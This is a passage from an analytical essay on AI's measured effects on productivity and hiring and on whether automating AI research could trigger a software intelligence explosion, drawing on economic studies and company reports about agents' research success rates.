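The new version of Bun had to do what the old one did, and automatic tests could compare the two. When a test failed, an agent could look up the correct behaviour, change the code and rerun the test as often as needed, so mistakes that the tests caught didn't have to ruin the project. Many parts of the program could also be rewritten separately, so no agent needed to understand the whole program. A large group of programmers who each joined for a few days might have made progress in a similar way.

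The rewrite does not show that agents could have designed Bun, since people had already decided what it should do. The tests can't reveal faults in situations they don't cover, or show whether the new code will be easy for programmers to maintain. We also can't infer a success rate from one success, because people are more likely to hear about projects that worked. It is remarkable that one engineer could supervise so much work, but the agents did not fully replace people. A company entering a new market has no earlier version to copy and no test it can run every few minutes.

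### Trials of AI assistance

Trials that compare people with and without AI can measure more directly how much it helps them. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and the worker decided whether to use them. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced workers gained the most. The most experienced became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

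The company did not assign most workers at random, so the study compares workers who received the assistant earlier with those who received it later. The assistant used a much older model than today's. The result shows that even a fairly weak model could help people with repetitive work, but it is a poor estimate of what current models could add.

In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced developers could use AI on each of their 246 real tasks in open-source projects. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them can therefore be badly wrong. The developers knew their code unusually well and used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown does not describe programming with current agents.

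A more recent METR trial suggested a speed-up, but Mogensen and Stockton caution in *Beyond benchmarks* that problems with its method limit confidence in the result. Some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or held back tasks they especially wanted AI for. The trial therefore probably missed some of the largest gains. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Such trials will become harder to run as more people refuse to give up AI for the comparison.

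These studies and the consultant experiment show that AI assistance can bring large gains on suitable tasks but can also slow people down or lead them to worse answers. They don't show what would happen without people, because a person was responsible for the work in every study, with or without AI. AI could perform worse or better alone than its effect as an assistant suggests. A customer-support assistant that makes people 15% faster might fail if it had to handle every call alone. Conversely, a trial of assistance wouldn't measure the gain from removing people where they only hinder the work, as they do in computer chess.

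A controlled test of whether AI can replace people would have to assign some real projects to AI alone and others to people, then follow both for months, including the cost of corrections and clients' later complaints. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare AI's work with a person's, but they don't follow the work after a judge has rated it. Mogensen and Stockton report that Ajeya Cotra would like AI companies to publish a simpler measure, the share of changes to their code that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Unlike the share of code that AI writes, this would show how often a company also lets AI check the code.

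## What has happened in firms and the labour market

One software company's records come close to the measure Cotra wants. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They submit their work as pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that someone normally reviews before they become part of the program. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, and people reviewed only 68%, so at least about 22% came from AI and had no human review.

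In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive, measured by pull requests. The gain was about 12% when a developer first used the tools and grew with months of use.

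Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The extra work seems to be real. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. But few companies offer conditions as good for AI as this one, which put no limit on spending and had many new projects. In code repositories created since 2022, the gain was 44%. In older ones it was about 12%, which could be due to chance. He and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper bound on what is typical in the industry.

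### Where the gain in software was lost

The company first ran short of reviewers. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with human comments fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

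Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but does not rule out hidden faults or code that will be hard to maintain. AI had taken over part of the human task that was limiting output, but nobody yet knows whether it did that part as well as people do.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined later stages between writing code and finishing a product. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Developers from the same period who seemed not to use AI would have been a less reliable comparison, because many may have used it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete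 a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

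Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. Under the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.25, unlimited coding would raise output by only about 26% if coding had accounted for half of software spending, unless people moved to the remaining tasks.

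Human bottlenecks may not explain the whole decline. An AI tool might write 200 lines where a person would have written 50, so part of the seventeenfold increase may not have been useful work. But if each release now contains more improvements, the 30% rise in releases understates the gain.

Demirer and colleagues found a general rise in new apps from mid-2025 in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. A growing share of the apps attracted hardly any users. Either the additional apps are poor or customers are slow to discover them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may be where AI helps most. If customers' attention is the limit, an AI with human-like generality would face it too.

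### The gap among young workers

More output per developer need not mean fewer jobs, because cheaper software could lead customers to buy more of it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for employment effects in the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap, the study's headline figure, was 15% a year earlier.

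Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of widespread job losses. The gap among young workers came from slower hiring. They did not leave or lose exposed jobs at a higher rate than other jobs, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention suggestive evidence from California of more lay-offs among exposed graduates.

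The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Claude complete tasks rather than help with them. Young workers also lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers did better where people learn through practice. This pattern fits Patel's view that people remain useful because of what they learn on the job.

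Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. When they compared only the most and least exposed groups, the gap among young workers was about 18 percentage points. It shrank to 9 points after they accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation. After they also accounted for remote work and interest rates, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Education could be a separate cause or part of how AI has its effect, since AI may be best at what people learn in college. Exposed and less exposed jobs had also followed somewhat different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

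### Remote work as another explanation

The jobs that AI can help with are largely those that people can do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between measures of the two, with software developers near the top of both and electricians near the bottom. Beginners who work from home are harder to supervise and learn less from colleagues, so remote work could itself make firms prefer experienced people.

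Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They compared changes in hiring across occupations with different levels of exposure to AI and to remote work. When they tested the two separately, a large difference in exposure to either predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared. Firms that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

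Other evidence supports this explanation. The junior share of hires began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that remote work could account for as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, even though graduates are much more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

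But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work alone, using Lambert and Schindler's measure, their 18-point gap fell only to 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people in jobs up to mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler look at the junior share of new hires up to 2025. Lambert and Schindler say their results do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

The two causes may also work together. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning), the Harvard economist David Deming suggests that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate routine tasks that machines could more easily take over. Consistent with this, a study by Schubert found that firms that moved further towards remote work during the pandemic later mentioned AI more often in their job advertisements (described in Steele and Cruz, 2026, *Helping People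 Choose Careers in the Age of AI*). If Deming is right, statistically adjusting for remote work could remove part of AI's real effect.

### A natural experiment with coding assistants

To separate the two causes, researchers need to know which firms adopted AI and when, and some firms must have adopted it early for reasons unrelated to hiring. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code with GitHub and together employed 38% of US programmers. Each firm reviewed its GitHub contract on a schedule set before GitHub began selling its AI assistant, Copilot, to companies in January 2023. A review brought together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who had to approve a new tool, so firms with earlier reviews tended to adopt Copilot earlier. There is no obvious reason those firms would also have had more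 remote work.

A year after their review, firms were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers than firms not yet reviewed. Only some of the reviewed firms had adopted Copilot because of the review. If the whole difference came from them, Copilot reduced their technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 workers a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced engineers did not change.

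Raymond and Dillon found no increase in departures and no change in the total number of technical staff. The lost hires amount to less than 0.2% of an average firm's workforce each quarter, so a firm can stop replacing beginners for some time before its headcount falls noticeably. Hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff did not fall, so a general hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation.

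In the customer-support study that Raymond co-wrote, less experienced workers gained the most from AI. Yet firms with Copilot hired fewer beginners. A firm may decide it needs fewer beginners if AI lets each one do the work of two.

Firms also became choosier about senior staff. New hires into experienced software jobs had about 1.3 more years of potential experience. Firms filled about 13% fewer of these jobs from outside, while the number they filled from within stayed the same. Knowledge of a firm's own systems seems to have kept its value, as Patel would expect.

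The results apply only to firms that adopted Copilot because of a contract review, and smaller employers may have hired some of the people these firms turned away. Raymond and Dillon estimate that wider economic conditions account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though reporting a large fall in hiring is unlikely to help it sell Copilot. The data end in June 2025, before firms widely used agents, so the estimates could be too low for late 2026.

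Even so, this is the strongest evidence that AI has replaced some skilled work. Copilot in those years mostly completed code and answered questions. It did not learn on the job, yet it was enough for firms to hire far fewer junior programmers.

### Denmark and other firm-level evidence

Lambert and Schindler report a different result from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard linked representative surveys of AI adoption to official labour records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Unlike the exposure studies, this one measured whether people used AI. But it only covers the period up to late 2024, before capable agents were available, and data on earnings and hours can easily miss people whom firms never hired. A small average effect is therefore compatible with a sharp fall in hiring for one kind of junior job.

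A study by the financial company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs points in the opposite direction from the Copilot results. According to Steele and Cruz, it compared firms that had begun paying for AI with firms that would do so later, covering nearly 22,000 in all. The third of firms that spent the most had 10.2% more staff after two years, largely because they hired more beginners. They spent an average of only $33 a month per employee. Steele and Cruz doubt that so little money caused so much growth, and firms that expect to grow may buy more of everything, including AI.

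Direct replacement is easier to see in freelance work, where a client can stop buying without dismissing anyone. Steele and Cruz cite a study by Demirci and co-authors that found freelance postings for writing and programming fell by about 21% between 2023 and 2025. Inside companies, managers have more often discouraged new hiring. In 2025 the head of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told staff to show that AI couldn't do a job before they asked to hire someone. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, did dismiss engineers that year, but for refusing to use AI.

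### Adoption and spending

Estimates of AI adoption depend on who answers and what counts as use. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023, according to Employ America, a policy research group. The Census Bureau changed the question in November 2025, so comparing that figure directly with later answers would be misleading. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put adoption among workers at close to 50%. A firm may not report using AI even when its employees use it, and a worker who occasionally asks a chatbot to improve an e-mail may count as a user.

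Adoption has been much faster in software. By mid-2025, 62% of the firms in Raymond and Dillon's sample had bought Copilot, usually for most of their technical staff. Brief excerpts from other surveys suggest that wide use often comes with small effects. Yotzov and co-authors, for example, found widespread use of generative AI, but their respondents reported little impact on employment.

Spending on AI tools shows how much buyers value them, but it is a poor guide to how much work AI has taken over, because it partly reflects hopes of future gains. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, a rate of over $10,000 a year. The company evidently thought this was worthwhile, but output per developer rose to only about 1.7 times its earlier level, so the cost of AI per pull request rose more than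 tenfold.

### Why the overall effects are still modest

A study reported by Money found that by August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of occupations in the US had not shifted noticeably more than it had after earlier technologies. The payroll data up to June 2026 also show no widespread job losses. This could be because AI lacks abilities that most work requires, because firms are slow to use the abilities it has, or because the effects are too recent to appear in the data.

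Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that AGI is a milestone, expect AI to spread slowly. They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a technology, companies turn it into products, people begin to use the products, and organisations change how they work. The last two stages are slow. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that AI could be as transformative as the industrial revolution, and that a break such as AI improving itself could make past experience a poor guide.

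The company with the doubling target fits this account fairly well. It had good tools and unlimited budgets, yet the gain took ten months and came with a new way of reviewing code. However, Anthropic released stronger models during that time, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience.

The developers in the study by Demirer and colleagues were already using AI, so slow adoption can't explain why releases rose by only 30%. Either the tools could not do the later stages of development well enough, or teams had not yet reorganised those stages around them. Slow adoption is a more plausible explanation outside software, where far fewer firms have built AI into their work.

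Some effects are probably also too recent to measure. The Copilot data end in mid-2025 and the Danish data earlier, while the gap among young US workers was still widening in June 2026. However, *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, so early figures may exaggerate the lasting harm to workers.

These explanations have different implications for whether transformative AI requires human-like generality. If firms are slow to adapt or the data are late, today's kind of AI could still transform the economy. If AI lacks a necessary ability, that strengthens the case for requiring generality only if the ability is something like learning on the job, because ordinary training might fix a narrower weakness, such as being bad at reviewing code.

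An experiment could separate the first two explanations, missing ability and slow diffusion. Researchers would randomly assign a large number of similar firms to two groups. The first would keep one model for a year or two but could change its procedures, and the second would receive each new model but not reorganise. If the first group stopped improving and the second moved ahead, missing ability would be the main limit. If the first group kept improving, the main limit would be slow diffusion. Few companies would agree to use an outdated model for that long. But Raymond and Dillon point out that software suppliers regularly sell upgrades at scheduled contract reviews, so researchers could repeat their method with agents and later models.

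To find out whether the effects are only delayed, researchers would need to track the same firms' hours, output, sales, profits and hiring by level of experience over time. If sales and profits rose a year or two after output did, the current national figures would be out of date. If firms produced much more code for years without selling more or needing fewer people, the cause would have to be a lasting bottleneck in the remaining work or a lack of demand for the extra software.

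## The argument that automating AI research is enough

If every industry has bottlenecks like the ones that held back software firms, automating the economy one task at a time could take decades. Some researchers think companies could do it faster by automating just one field, AI research, because this would produce better AI, which could then automate the rest.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2024. "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research," he wrote in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his essay series Situational Awareness. He describes an AI researcher's job as reading papers, thinking of ideas, testing them on a computer, interpreting the results and starting again, none of which requires a robot. He expected companies to have enough chips by about 2027 to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers,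 who could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. Developers would then need about 100,000 times less computing power to reach a given level of ability. The resulting AI would solve robotics and speed up other sciences, and the economy might grow by 30% a year or more.

Aschenbrenner's essay takes AGI as its starting point. He imagines automated researchers that are as intelligent as the smartest people and learn from the experience of all their copies. He therefore argues that AI could start a transformation before it has a body or is used in most industries, but he doesn't claim that it could do so without human-like learning.

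### A feedback loop in software

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could replace any remote researcher at a leading AI company and the supply of chips then stopped growing. Progress could come only from software, which includes algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around a model. If progress still accelerated, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

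The computing power used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so automating AI research would greatly expand the research workforce. Eth and Davidson guess that software efficiency, which had been doubling about every six months, might then double every month or two. Better software would also let the same chips do more research, but further improvements would become harder to find.

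They use a simple example to show how these two forces compete. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, the doublings speed up so much that efficiency would reach infinity after eight months, although a real system would run into physical limits first. Progress accelerates whenever each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last.

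### The returns parameter

Eth and Davidson summarise this condition with a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. One doubling of software therefore takes 1/*r* doublings of total research, which multiplies the total by 2^(1/*r*). Each software doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. Because the AI workforce has doubled in the meantime, the time required changes by a factor of

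2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 1.2 this is about 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. At *r* = 0.7 it is about 1.35, so each takes 35% longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until software is 32 times as good | Time until it is about 1,000 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 months | 4.5 years |
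| 1 | 1 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

Eth and Davidson think that even at *r* = 0.7, AI would improve about as much in the first year as it did in a typical recent year, when developers were also adding chips.

The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, that twice as many copies do twice as much useful work, and that *r* stays the same. In practice, copies working in parallel would duplicate some of each other's work, which would bring every row closer to *r* = 1. Eventually *r* must also fall to zero, because there is a limit to how much a fixed set of chips can do, though nobody knows how far away that limit is.

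### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* from human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. It measured research effort in that field by counting the people who published papers, which doesn't capture changes in how good the researchers were. Its central estimates for less relevant fields run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

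Eth and Davidson first raise the estimate to between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out improvements such as new abilities and better use of tools. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power grew rapidly during the period studied and may have caused some of the progress that the method attributes to researchers. Both adjustments are largely guesswork. The final range includes values well below and well above 1, so the evidence does not settle whether progress would accelerate. Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software intelligence explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%.

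### The last few per cent of research

AI research consists of many tasks. By Amdahl's law, if 1% of the work continues at its present pace, research as a whole can become at most 100 times faster. At that limit, ten years of research would still take about five weeks.

Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the earlier paper on weak links with Aghion and Chad Jones, models research in a similar way in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He finds that a small improvement in machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of research spending. If machines account for 20% of a laboratory's budget, making them 10% more productive speeds up progress by about 2%. Their share shrinks as they improve, unless they also take over more tasks.

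His formula also shows that the limit of 100 applies when research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a laboratory could work up to 10,000 times faster if it had unlimited machine output for 99% of its tasks and moved all its people to the rest. The remaining tasks might therefore limit research less than Amdahl's law suggests, but machines would still have to do almost everything that researchers do.

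Aschenbrenner accepts that the last 10% of an AI researcher's job could be especially hard to automate, and expects this to delay full automation by a couple of years. Whether it only causes a delay depends on what that work is. If people are only needed to approve large experiments, companies can change their procedures. But if people are needed to judge which experiments are worth running, a skill they develop over years, AI may need to learn in a more human-like way. Aschenbrenner suggests instead training models to predict the results of millions of experiments, which would avoid the need for human-like learning if a company could afford to run that many.

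### Computing power and training time

Companies already use most of their research computing power for experiments, so a million additional researchers would have to share the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs.

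Aschenbrenner considers limited computing power for experiments the most important bottleneck to automated AI research. His friend James Bradbury pointed out that tens of thousands of academics contribute little to progress at the leading companies, and attributed this to the academics' lack of computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics worked on other problems and didn't know the companies' unpublished methods. He thinks automated researchers could use chips at least ten times as effectively as people do, by checking code thoroughly before each run and testing more ideas at small scale.

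Small experiments can sometimes be used to predict how larger models will behave. OpenAI, for example, predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. But Eth and Davidson acknowledge that small experiments may not be a good guide to much larger models, in which case useful experiments would keep needing more computing power.

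Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more sceptical in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They note that computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that progress depends on experiments. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. They calculate that if the elasticity between researchers and computing power were the same, a software intelligence explosion would stall before software became ten times as efficient.

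Under the weak-link formula, if researchers' pay makes up a third of research costs and the elasticity is 0.7, an unlimited supply of research labour would raise research output by a factor of only 2.6, as long as experiments did not become cheaper. Nobody knows the true elasticity for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to estimate it, by Whitfill and Wu, was inconclusive.

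Training a leading model also takes months. Eth and Davidson expect automated researchers to spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training. If the first training run took two months and each later one took 25% less time than the last, any number of runs would fit into eight months. With a 10% reduction each time, the runs could take up to 20 months in total.

Limits on chips and training time could prevent an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, but they are not evidence that transformative AI requires human-like generality. An AI that learned exactly as people do would also need computers for its experiments, though perhaps fewer. Because companies can add chips, these limits mainly affect when transformative AI arrives.

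### Whether the loop already sustains itself

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes economic growth models that reach different conclusions about bottlenecks. In the model by Aghion and co-authors, tasks that are hard to improve limit growth even when machines produce ideas. Davidson and co-authors (2026) find that growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. The main question is therefore how long humans keep doing the bottleneck tasks.

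Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 how strong the feedback loop was. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI can keep speeding up progress without growth in outside inputs such as people and computing power. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

Their estimate has three parts:

- The return to research, which plays the same role as *r*, is about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the amount of research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
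- Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.
- The gain in research productivity from each additional point is unknown.

The loop would sustain itself only if those 4.5 points at least doubled research effort, which works out to roughly 15% more research productivity per point.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% would require about a ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

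The conclusion depends on some uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold. If the other numbers stayed the same, this would lower the threshold to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But if engineers were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point, below both thresholds. The estimated gain is also an average over more than a year, so the latest models may add more per point.

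This conclusion is compatible with METR's finding that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress, because AI can speed up research even if the loop does not sustain itself. It also does not contradict Eth and Davidson, who ask how strong the loop would be once AI did all the research.

### Whether AI research requires broad abilities

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could automate research before most other work. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do require nothing beyond abstract reasoning, including just one of the five most important. The others involve work such as handling samples and directing studies. They argue that to do a whole research job, an AI would have to operate software, coordinate with people and stay coherent through long, complex projects. An AI with these abilities could also do many jobs that are more routine, so they expect companies to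 automate a large share of ordinary work first.

They also think that research contributes less to economic growth than people assume. By their estimate, it accounts for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, while additional equipment and other capital account for about half. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. They therefore expect most of AI's value to come from automating work throughout the economy.

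Critics reply that medical science is a poor guide to AI research because AI research needs no laboratory bench. They say companies might automate AI research before other remote work because AI researchers are very well paid, few regulations require a human to do the job, and AI companies understand the work and have detailed records of it. They also argue that research tolerates mistakes better than surgery does, since one excellent idea can make up for many failed ones, and that a government might care more about AI for weapons or chip design than about total output.

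AI has so far progressed further in programming than in the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, which gives the critics some support. But writing code is only part of AI research, and progress in programming does not show how well AI can run a research programme for months.

The argument about value does not refute the claim that automating AI research is enough, because even if most of the gains come from ordinary jobs, automated research might produce the AI that does those jobs. The argument about abilities is more serious. If an AI must be able to do most other remote work in order to do all of AI research, this route to transformation requires broad competence. Erdil and Barnett still leave open whether the AI must acquire this competence as people do. Developers might train it separately for each kind of work and have it use notes to stay coherent on long projects.

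### From AI research to the rest of the economy

The shortcut also depends on progress in AI research carrying over to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. In their model, the narrow abilities can accelerate without the broad ones, for example because other fields lack training data. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mostly in easily checked work such as software and mathematics.

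Even a narrow acceleration might be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It would continue only if AI also became able to improve the other process.

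They suspect that AI researchers could become very good at raising benchmark scores but remain worse at finding major breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently in new environments. But they think a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from little data and updates its weights during use. Aschenbrenner expects automated research to remove whatever limits keep AI out of other fields. He thinks robotics is mainly a problem of algorithms and would delay the wider effects by a few years at most. Patel doubts that automated researchers could discover human-like learning without already having it.

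This objection challenges the claim that human-like generality is unnecessary, because it concerns what automated research must produce before AI can transform other work. If Patel is right, AI might improve rapidly at code and mathematics while developers still had to collect data for each other field. In Aschenbrenner's view, AI would not need human-like learning to begin the process, but might acquire it before most of the economic effects arrived.

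## How much of AI research is automated

No company has yet fully automated its AI research, so nobody can observe what would follow. But leading AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of the work AI already does. These figures are hard to compare because some count lines of code, some count completed tasks, and others rate how much a person was still involved.

### Dividing AI research into tasks

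Economists often study automation with O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 US occupations into tasks. Epoch AI found it too coarse to describe AI research. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything they do.

In June 2026, Epoch AI therefore proposed its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. The categories are choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Epoch AI's researchers split a task in two if AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. They took particular care with tasks that require taste, such as deciding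 whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. They then rated each task on the following scale.

| Rating | What AI contributes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasional convenience, such as looking something up or polishing a text |
| 2 (assists) | Meaningful speed-ups on parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
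| 3 (collaborates) | Large chunks of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4 (leads) | Most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 (autonomous) | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI acknowledges that such ratings are subjective. The list also describes how people do research now, and AI might not need to do all the same tasks. For example, AI systems with other ways to communicate might never have to write a memo summarising their findings. An average can also hide a task with a low rating. If 59 of 60 tasks were at level 5 and one was at level 0, the average would be 4.9, but all research might still have to wait for that one task.

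### What agents complete at OpenAI

OpenAI has published its agents' success rates on different kinds of research task, which show more directly where the agents do well. The table combines figures from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), as given by Infobae in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) and by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

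| Task given to an agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The rate for writing code is low even though programming is one of the models' strongest fields. This may be partly because researchers give agents difficult code to write but routine runs to monitor.

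AI tools with a low success rate can still be useful when their failures are easy to discard. In *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Toner, Beers and colleagues describe an employee of a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built himself. The large number of bad ones would not have mattered much if he could quickly identify them.

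Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that some of this rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

Even the higher rates are far below what a whole project would require. If an agent had a 35% chance of succeeding at each of five independent tasks, it would complete all five without help only about 0.5% of the time. If a person stepped in after each failure, the agent could still do a good part of the work.

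Agents have contributed least to deciding what to work on. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity between January and August by Epoch AI's categories and found that high-level planning was rare. Researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, credited people with every central idea they identified. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

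### What the headline figures count

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May 2026. This is a share of lines, not working time. If engineers wrote as much code as before and Claude added four times as many lines, Claude's share would be 80% even though nobody had saved any time.

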